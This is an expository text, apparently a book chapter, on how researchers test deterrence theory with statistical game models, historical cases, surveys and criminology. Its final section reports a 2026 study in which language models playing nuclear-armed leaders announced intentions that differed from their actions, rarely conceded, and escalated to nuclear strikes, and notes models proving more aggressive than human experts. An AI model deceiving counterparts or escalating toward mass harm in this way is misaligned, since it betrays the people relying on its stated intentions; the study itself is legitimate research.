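Signorino and Tarar used Huth and Russett's set of crises. They considered variables for the balance of forces at the scene, after mobilization and over a long war, as well as nuclear weapons, alliances, arms supplies, trade, borders, past crises, bargaining style, democracy and the date. They kept those that were statistically significant.

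The fitted model suggests that defenders were more likely to fight if they were democracies, had nuclear weapons or traded heavily with the country they were protecting. They were less likely to fight for countries they had supplied with many arms. Fearon had noticed the same pattern and suggested that supplying arms may be an easier substitute for a real commitment.

Some effects reverse direction, as in the table above. Signorino and Tarar calculated what nuclear weapons would do for defenders in three invented situations.

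| Forces of the defender's side compared with the challenger's | Chance of war without nuclear weapons | Chance of war with them |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 2% | 99% |
| Three quarters as large | 96% | 76% |
| A quarter larger | 24% | 0 |

In the weakest position, nuclear weapons make the defender willing to fight but do not yet deter the challenger. In the other two positions, they make deterrence more likely. With each successive row, the defender also trades somewhat more with the country it protects and supplies it with more arms.

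The model classified the challenger's action correctly in 56 of the 58 crises, or 96.5 percent, and the full outcome in 54, or 93 percent. Always guessing that the challenger would hold back would have been right in 34 crises, or 59 percent, on both measures.

This is a large improvement, but Signorino and Tarar had fitted the model to these same crises. It has 21 coefficients, about one for every three crises, and dropping the weaker variables helped it match this sample. Its predictions are also suspiciously sharp, as often happens in models with many coefficients and few cases. In the middle situation above without nuclear weapons, making the challenger a democracy raises the predicted chance of deterrence from about 0 to 99 percent.

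Predicting crises left out of the data used to fit the model is a harder test. Signorino and Tarar removed two disputes between the Soviet Union and Japan over the border of Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in northeast China, and fitted the model again. In 1937 Japan matched the Soviet forces at the scene and the Soviets withdrew. In 1938 Japan sent half as many troops as the Soviets and the two sides fought. The refitted model gave deterrence in 1937 a probability near 1 and war in 1938 a probability of 0.97. This is better evidence, but it comes from very few cases, and Signorino and Tarar had chosen the variables using all 58 crises.

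They also used the model to estimate what would have happened in the Berlin blockade of 1948 if the United States had had no nuclear weapons. It predicts that the Americans would almost certainly have given up the city. The calculation changes only that fact, but Fearon's argument suggests that the Soviet Union might then have chosen a different challenge, or made the same one with different aims.

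Signorino and Tarar acknowledge that their game begins after threats have been made, so selection may affect the results. In the fitted model, challengers value war more highly when the defender has an alliance with the country they threaten. The alliance probably deterred challengers that valued war less, rather than making war more attractive.

### Do states learn from each other's moves?

A threat can reveal something about the state that makes it, as when only determined states threatened the allied province. In *Revealing Preferences*, Lewis and Schultz (2003) derived an estimation method directly from a crisis game in which states have private information. Analysts can use it to infer payoffs from how crises ended while still assuming that states reason about what their rivals know.

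They compared it with a version of the game in which both sides have the same information and choose with some error, as Signorino had proposed in 1999. If each error is independent, a state that makes a threat by mistake is no more likely to fight later. With private information, the same hidden preference can influence both the threat and the later decision to fight.

Later researchers disagreed about what such comparisons show. Jonathan Wand argued in 2006 that the differences between Lewis and Schultz's two models came from different assumptions about the distribution of types, not from signaling. Whang (2010), in *Empirical Implications of Signaling Models*, argued that existing models left little room for states to change their beliefs, and proposed a model that calculates how much those beliefs should change. How much learning an analyst finds in the record therefore depends partly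 on the model.

### Estimating audience costs

Researchers have also used strategic estimation to measure audience costs, the penalties leaders face for backing down. Earlier studies usually assumed that these costs were higher in democracies. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) instead estimated them separately for each country from monthly records of disputes between 1993 and 2007.

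In their game, two countries choose each month between peace, a crisis-level action such as a threat, and war. The more hostile of the two choices determines the situation in the next month. A country incurs its audience cost if it steps down while its rival does not. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco assumed that countries value each month 90 percent as much as the one before.

They then calculated how each country would behave toward each rival if its audience costs were higher. In 81 percent of cases, the country would start more disputes, because it could expect its rival to back down. Yet in two thirds of cases, the two countries would spend less time in disputes over the long run, partly because the rival would start fewer. Democracy predicted the estimated costs only moderately well. A free press raised the costs, and having a rival lowered them.

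These percentages are simulated changes in the fitted model, not changes anyone observed. The costs are also inferred from behavior, so a country that refuses to back down because it wrongly expects its rival to yield could look like one whose leaders fear punishment at home.

### When the same payoffs allow several outcomes

Step 5 of the method requires a single probability for each outcome. The two-move game provides one because the defender's choice does not depend on its beliefs. More complicated games can have several equilibria for the same payoffs, as in the earlier example of two states that each threatened the other's province.

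Software that computes only one equilibrium may reject the true payoffs because it computed the wrong one. The calculated fit can also jump when a small change in the payoffs makes an equilibrium disappear. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019), in *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, show that this can happen even if the game that produced the data has only one equilibrium, because the search must also evaluate other payoffs.

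Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found in experiments that existing techniques frequently failed to recover the correct payoffs of a standard crisis game, no matter how much data was available. They proposed three better techniques and applied them to economic sanctions. They found a U-shaped relationship between audience costs and leaders' readiness to threaten sanctions, which the older techniques had missed.

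### Accurate predictions from the wrong beliefs

These methods assume that beliefs are in equilibrium. In Signorino and Tarar's model, *p* is both the probability that the defender will fight, given everything the analyst has measured, and the challenger's belief about that probability. The weights are estimated from all 58 crises, so the beliefs assigned to a challenger in 1886 depend partly on how defenders behaved decades later.

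Suppose defenders fight 24 percent of the time when attacked, but challengers think they fight only 10 percent of the time. With the payoffs in the first table of this method, 64 of 100 challengers attack and the defender fights about 15 of them. An analyst who assumes challengers' beliefs are accurate will set *p* at 0.24, and the model then predicts only 44 attacks if the prize is worth 10. If the prize is unknown, the estimate of its value will rise to about 19, and the model will match the record perfectly.

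The problem was that challengers did not believe the threat, but the analyst would conclude that they believed it and wanted the province badly, and might recommend harsher punishment or concessions. If the defender corrected the challengers' belief, the number of attacks would fall from 64 to 44.

A good fit is therefore evidence that challengers acted as if they had certain payoffs and accurate beliefs. It can count against models that fit worse, such as one in which challengers ignore the balance of forces. But it cannot show that the beliefs were accurate, because the method assumes they were.

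The record can sometimes hint that challengers' beliefs were mistaken. In Fearon's table, trade was the exception. Defenders fought more often for their larger trading partners, so threats on behalf of those partners should have succeeded less often if challengers had taken the trade into account. They were no less likely to succeed. Fearon suggests that challengers may have overlooked the trade, though he doubts that such a crude measure could detect the error.

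As with reference points, researchers need independent evidence to tell a mistaken belief from a strong motive. Tingley and Wang (2010) could ask players in a laboratory crisis game what they believed about their opponents, in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*. For a past government, the nearest substitute is what its leaders wrote and said to each other before they decided.

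## Do leaders form and revise beliefs as the models assume?

Historians and political psychologists have read what leaders wrote and said before going to war, and many doubt that real beliefs behave like the *p* in the models. In a signaling game, the challenger knows how often soft defenders bluff, it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and its wish to attack doesn't affect its estimate of the defender's resolve. Critics have disputed all three assumptions, and researchers have begun to test them on legislators, voters and criminals.

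### Leaders who think their intentions are obvious

Jervis argued in 1982 that leaders know how hard it is to read other governments but generally believe that their own intentions are clear, especially when they have no plans to expand, so they seldom ask how their actions look to an adversary. When American forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, American leaders did not intend to threaten China and thought everybody could see this. But China's leaders expected a conquered North Korea to threaten them, and they entered the war.

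The same confidence can lead a government to misjudge third countries. During a dispute with Japan in 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt exaggerated the danger of war so that Britain would restrain the Japanese. British officials concluded that the United States, not Japan, needed restraining, and became less willing to help.

In 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would keep fighting after Poland fell because he believed the two countries had enough interests in common to make peace. According to Jervis, British leaders knew their own outlook so well that they assumed others knew it too. To see that Hitler might doubt their resolve, they would have had to admit that their past conduct, such as agreeing at Munich in 1938 to let him take part of Czechoslovakia, could look like a willingness to abandon friends.

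An example with invented numbers shows how two sides can disagree about what the same event reveals. Suppose that before Munich, Hitler thought it 50 percent likely that Britain was determined enough to fight a long war. He also thought that a determined Britain would sign the Munich agreement 30 percent of the time, and a less determined one 90 percent of the time. The agreement should then have lowered his estimate to 25 percent (0.15/0.60). If British leaders thought that a determined Britain would sign just as readily as a less determined one, to gain time to rearm, they would have expected his estimate to stay at 50 percent. Both sides would be using Bayes' rule correctly. The signaling games rule out this disagreement because they assume that everybody knows how often each type of defender makes each move.

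Churchill, then out of office, told a German diplomat in 1938 that a war would go on "to the bitter end" like the last one. Jervis thinks that Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, could have made a similar effort in 1939 by explaining why he had abandoned appeasement. Jervis grants that it is very hard to convince an enemy of what one will do several years into a war.

American officials made the opposite mistake about North Vietnam. They misjudged what the challenger valued rather than how it saw them. Walt Rostow, one of President Johnson's advisers, argued that the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, "has an industrial complex to protect" and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose. The North kept fighting through almost unprecedented punishment.

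Jervis recommends that every government give an office the job of reconstructing how its adversaries see the world. The British tried this during the Second World War, with some success. Jervis also wants policy papers to describe how each option would look to the governments it is meant to influence.

### Images that change slowly

Cognitive psychologists have found that people's images of others change slowly and persist despite contrary evidence. Jervis infers that a state with a reputation for backing down will gain little from speeches or symbolic gestures, and can change its image only by running an obvious risk or fighting a costly conflict. A state known for standing firm can avoid some confrontations without harming its reputation.

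A signal could fail to deter a challenger that revises its beliefs too slowly. In the province example, a mobilization should raise the challenger's belief that the defender is hard from 0.1 to 0.27, which is enough to deter an attack. A challenger that revises its belief by only half that much reaches about 0.185, values attacking at 0.75 and does so. In laboratory studies of the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people revised probabilities in the right direction but too little. They needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should have.

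A leader whose beliefs barely move may be reasoning correctly from a firm prior. If the challenger had started with a belief of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same mobilization should have raised it only to about 0.03. An observer who sees no change in the challenger's conduct can't tell whether the challenger is stubborn or had good reasons for its earlier opinion. Jervis admitted that his claims about slow-changing reputations were plausible but lacked empirical evidence.

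### When the wish to act shapes the belief

According to Lebow and Stein's *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989), deterrence theories generally assume that an attacker is looking for gains and has no domestic troubles, but historical studies rarely find attackers like this. Lebow and Stein describe the theories as being about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments."

Egypt lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in 1967. Stein studied five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered using force. The leaders talked mostly about Egypt's own needs, such as recovering the Sinai and calming a growing domestic crisis, and paid little attention to what Israel's interests might lead it to do.

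In 1973 Egypt's leaders knew that Israel was stronger and expected a major response with heavy losses. They attacked anyway, with a limited plan and the hope that other countries would impose a cease-fire before Israel could reverse their gains. The basic deterrence condition can explain this decision, because an intolerable status quo raises the critical risk.

The Egyptian leaders' decision in 1969 is harder to fit to the models. When they began a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, they thought Israel was very unlikely to respond by bombing deep inside Egypt, but it did. They assumed that Israel would find its casualties unbearable but would not escalate to reduce them. In Stein's view, they could neither accept the status quo nor mount the campaign needed to retake the Sinai, so they convinced themselves that a smaller war would work.

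A person who sees no good option settles on the least bad one, then exaggerates its advantages and avoids information that counts against it. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann call this *bolstering*. A government can do the same if officials learn to report what their leaders hope to hear. Lebow found this pattern in Germany in 1914, in the United States before China entered the Korean War, and in India before its border war with China in 1962.

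In the models, the challenger's need to act affects how high *p* must be to deter it, but not *p* itself. If bolstering is common, need also lowers *p*. For example, the challenger that expects to lose 15 by doing nothing has a critical risk of 0.5. If the evidence supports a *p* of 0.6 but the challenger's need to act leads it to settle on 0.4, it attacks, although an unbiased challenger in the same position would hold back. Relieving the pressure on it would lower its critical risk to 0.2 and give it less reason to deceive itself.

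Lebow and Stein's cases are weaker evidence about how often leaders engage in wishful thinking, because they are mostly failures of deterrence and so are subject to the selection effect. A reasonable gamble that failed can also look like wishful thinking to someone who knows how it ended.

### Must a model describe how leaders think?

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended the theory in the same journal, in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989). They praised the historical work but argued that its methods were too biased to test the theory, and that rational choice models describe behavior, not conscious thought. They disagreed with each other about whether leaders often come close to calculating expected utilities, but held that either view was compatible with the theory as long as leaders' choices followed its axioms.

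In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued that people can behave as a model predicts without doing its calculations. Their example was an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the equations that govern the balls. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer have since argued that deterrence is an intuitive response. If so, people could follow its logic without working it out.

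Jervis rejected the comparison with skilled players in a second article, *Rational Deterrence* (1989). He pointed out that leaders face far more complicated problems than athletes do, get much less practice, and seldom see a clear result they could learn from.

Even if Achen and Snidal are right that choices are what matter, their defense has a problem, because one of the model's inputs is a state of mind. In their own account, the attacker's decision depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability of retaliation, which depends in turn on its prior beliefs about the defender.

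Two challengers may both attack the province when the defender does nothing, but for different reasons. The first thinks the defender is 10 percent likely to fight and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The second has already decided to attack for domestic reasons and collects arguments for doing so. Both act as if *p* were below 0.2, so a model with *p* = 0.1 describes both choices correctly. But if the defender mobilizes, the first challenger holds back and the second still attacks. The model therefore wrongly predicts how the second challenger responds to a new threat, which is the prediction a defender would want to rely on.

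The "as if" defense therefore works for summarizing a pattern of choices that will continue under the same conditions. To predict how an adversary will react to something new, an analyst also needs to know how the adversary forms its beliefs. Lebow and Stein similarly treat the probability of retaliation as an extra assumption that needs its own test. They cite the game theorist Barry O'Neill, who wrote that whether players adopt the beliefs in an equilibrium "is an empirical question." Jervis agrees that only empirical research can supply the beliefs that rational theories take as given.

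In May 1967, Egypt's war minister, Shams al-Din Badran, estimated that Egyptian forces could handle the US Sixth Fleet if it intervened on Israel's side. A model can use this estimate as an input and predict a bold policy, but nothing in the model would have led an analyst to expect the estimate.

Achen and Snidal reasonably warn that leaders' reports of their own thinking are unreliable and that researchers should discount them more heavily than common sense suggests. Badran, for example, may have been boasting. Their warning is a reason to look for better measurements of belief, and researchers have since looked for them in archives, surveys and studies of crime.

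### Do adversaries remember past retreats?

In the reputation model, a defender that fights now looks tougher in later disputes. Jervis asked whether other states attach that reputation to the leader, the kind of government or the country. He also asked whether they consider only if the defender stood firm in the past, ignoring whether it had promised to. If so, a leader could not tie his hands by staking his country's reputation on a promise.

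A retreat might even lead observers to expect the defender to stand firm next time. In May 1975, weeks after the fall of South Vietnam, the United States used force to free the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodia had seized. Jervis writes that Washington was eager to show that withdrawing from Indochina did not mean it would give up its other interests. If observers expect states to behave this way, a challenger should be especially wary of a defender that has just backed down.

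In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press used government records to test two theories of how leaders judge threats. In the first, leaders look at whether the adversary kept its word in the past. In the second, they look at its current military power and what it has at stake. Press examined German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British views of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

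Press found that power and interests explained leaders' judgments much better than past conduct did. From 1958 to 1961 Khrushchev repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin and then let his deadlines pass. If leaders judged threats by past conduct, his credibility should have fallen each time, but it did not, which Press attributes to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. Press also argues that German assessments in August 1939 depended mainly on British and French military weakness, although Hitler's remark to his generals that month, that he had seen his enemies at Munich and they were "little worms," sounds like a judgment from past conduct. If Press is right, Munich lowered Hitler's estimate of British resolve by less than the calculation above assumed.

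Jonathan Mercer had reached a similar conclusion in 1996 by a different route. He argued that people explain an adversary's unwelcome behavior by its character and its welcome behavior by its circumstances. They therefore attribute an enemy's retreat, which is welcome, to its weak position at the time and expect it to stand firm in the next dispute. A defender could then hardly get a reputation for weakness among its enemies. But under Bayes' rule, a retreat lowers the adversary's belief that a defender is hard whenever a hard defender would have been less likely than a soft one to retreat.

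Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered these critics in 2015 with statistical evidence from many disputes. States that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also explained why historians could miss this. Past conduct may matter most before a crisis, when a challenger decides whom to confront. Once the crisis begins, everybody already knows the defender's record, so officials write memoranda about troop movements and other new information. Fearon found the same selection problem with alliances.

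Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that states that backed down faced more challenges doesn't show that challengers inferred a lack of resolve. A state may have backed down because it was weak, and faced more challenges because it was still weak. Controlling for power reduces this problem only as far as the measures of power are good. Their disagreement with Press is also narrower than it looks, since Press studied judgments within crises and they studied which states became targets.

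The political scientist Danielle Lupton adds evidence on one of Jervis's questions in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020). She argues that leaders acquire personal reputations through their early statements and behavior, and that first impressions are hard to change. If she is right, a new president does not simply inherit the last one's reputation, and a change of government moves the adversary's beliefs back toward its original prior.

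### How different people interpret the same signal

In a 2018 survey experiment, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon asked 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and members of the Israeli public to judge how likely a foreign leader was to stand firm in a hypothetical dispute. The researchers held the crisis fixed and changed only the defender's signal, varying whether the leader made a public threat, which ties his hands, or mobilized troops, which sinks costs.

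Both signals raised the legislators' estimates of his resolve, and the public reacted in the same direction. This supports the models on a point critics had doubted, since legislators with experience of security policy treated costly signals as informative. But the legislators differed considerably in how much a signal affected their estimates, and their general attitudes to foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

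The mobilization example shows why such differences matter. Suppose four challengers start with a prior of 0.1 and see the same mobilization. All think hard defenders always mobilize, but they disagree about how often soft ones do.

| Soft defenders thought to mobilize | Belief that this defender is hard | Value of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −7.9 | Holds back |
| 30% | 0.27 | −3.5 | Holds back |
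| 60% | 0.16 | 2.2 | Attacks |
| 90% | 0.11 | 4.5 | Attacks |

No one in the table has made a reasoning error. The defender could pay for the same mobilization in each case and deter only the two challengers that think bluffing is rare. It would need to know which kind of challenger it faced to judge the signal's value.

In survey experiments for *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun asked Americans to interpret costly signals of peaceful intentions. People who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most. People who were already suspicious tended to dismiss the signals, so the two groups ended up further apart.

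People who update by Bayes' rule usually move closer together when they see the same evidence, but they can move apart if they disagree about what it indicates. Someone who believes that a hostile government would make a show of concessions learns little from concessions. Kertzer and colleagues instead favor *motivated skepticism*, the explanation that people hold evidence they dislike to a higher standard. Both explanations imply that the adversary who most needs convincing may be the hardest for a defender to convince.

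These studies have limits as evidence about deterrence. *The Price of Peace* concerned reassurance, and a suspicious person may believe a threat as readily as he dismisses a concession. The Israeli legislators judged an imaginary leader and had nothing at stake themselves. In another experiment, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo had ordinary citizens compare countries that differed in many ways. The citizens judged resolve by military capabilities, stakes, signals and past behavior, which suggests that Press's two theories each describe part of how people judge it. They also thought democracies less resolute than autocracies, although a common argument is that democratic leaders can make more credible threats.

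### What criminals believe about punishment

Criminologists can ask people how likely they think punishment is and then record who breaks the law, which researchers cannot do with heads of government. The psychologist Tom Tyler reviewed this work in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), written for an American military project on strategic deterrence. He reports that the perceived certainty of punishment influences behavior most, its speed less and its severity least. The effects are often statistically significant but weak. In Robert MacCoun's 1993 study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

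Under the basic condition, certainty has only a small advantage over severity. In the province example, raising *p* by half, from 0.1 to 0.15, lowers the value of attacking from 5 to 2.5, while raising *C* by half, from 40 to 60, lowers it to 3. A challenger that behaved like Tyler's offenders would respond modestly to the increase in *p* and hardly at all to the increase in *C*. Diminishing sensitivity, from prospect theory, explains part of the difference. Offenders may also care little about the last years of a long sentence because those years are far away.

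Tyler also cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that punishment has little or no effect until people think it about 30 percent likely. Vick worried that challengers might ignore probabilities below some much smaller threshold. If leaders ignored any risk of punishment below 30 percent, hardly any threat to start a nuclear war for an ally could work, and brinkmanship could not work at the risks in Schelling's and Powell's models.

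Offenders' beliefs respond to experience. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran (2011) used repeated interviews with more than 1,300 serious young offenders to study how arrests changed their estimates of the risk of getting caught. An offender who committed one crime and was arrested raised his estimate by about 6 percent, compared with no arrest. More experienced offenders responded less.

Bayes' rule predicts that difference, because one more arrest or escape changes an estimate less when the offender has more experience. Suppose an offender has committed ten crimes, been arrested for three and estimates the risk by dividing arrests by crimes. An arrest for his eleventh crime would put his estimate at 4/11, or 0.36, and escape would put it at 3/11, or 0.27. For an offender with 100 crimes and 30 arrests, the estimates would be 0.31 and 0.30. So people who do not calculate can still revise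 their beliefs roughly as the models assume, at least when they get frequent and clear feedback.

People can also learn that a threat of punishment is a bluff. In a 1982 study that Tyler cites, H. Laurence Ross found that publicizing a crackdown on drunk driving reduced offenses for a time. Drivers gradually realized that the chance of getting caught was still low and went back to driving drunk.

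Jervis pointed out that leaders get too little practice to learn this way, so the evidence from offenders is a better guide to how people learn in principle than to what a leader will believe in his first confrontation.

Certainty of punishment also means something different in the two fields. A burglar mainly wonders whether the police will catch him, whereas a state that invades its neighbor knows it will be identified and wonders whether the defender will accept the losses of fighting back. Those losses could include the destruction of the defender's cities, a risk police do not usually face when they arrest a burglar. The comparison is closest for covert attacks, such as those in cyberspace, where the attacker may hope that nobody identifies it.

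The finding on severity applies least to leaders. Researchers have compared shorter and longer prison sentences, and Tyler reports that decades of studies have failed to find evidence that the death penalty deters. But none of these punishments threatens an offender's whole society, and the weak effect of adding years to a sentence does not show how leaders would respond to the difference between a limited reprisal and a nuclear war.

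Some of Tyler's other conclusions fit the history of deterrence better. Threats of punishment work for crimes committed for money, such as burglary, but not for crimes committed in anger. In workplaces, rewards influence people more than penalties do, which is a reason to consider what a challenger gains by holding back. Tyler also warns that authorities overestimate the power of punishment, alienate the people they punish and respond to disappointing results with harsher penalties. He would rather they build *legitimacy*, the belief that an authority has the right to make rules. A rival state seldom grants a defender that right, so this remedy has no close equivalent between enemies.

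### A nuclear crisis between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded players' beliefs and decisions throughout a crisis, but the players were large language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the opponent, forecast its next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the player had chosen.

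Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that crossed the threshold of using tactical nuclear weapons. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The forecasts show how a reputation can mislead. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents came to expect this and escalated, and it lost every such game against the other two models. With a deadline approaching, it became far more aggressive and won 75 percent of its games. In one of them, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to follow through on its signals and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into an all-out strike. Gemini's forecast gave too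 much weight to past conduct and too little to what GPT-5.2 now stood to lose. Press's leaders mostly avoided this error.

These results are weak evidence about human leaders. The models were trained on text that probably included the classic works on deterrence, so behavior that resembles Schelling's theory may only reflect that training. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, including a taste for risk on one side, and no real cities or careers were at risk. The 25 percent figure does not measure how much the threat changed opponents' behavior, because it covers only what they did after a nuclear action and we don't know what they would have done without it.

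Payne argues that simulations are useful for studying strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. One reason for caution is an earlier comparison he cites, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's experiment can suggest hypotheses to test on people, such as whether a deadline makes leaders abandon a long habit of restraint. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two AI-played nuclear states with a border dispute, and they write that the source of AI escalation is still unknown.
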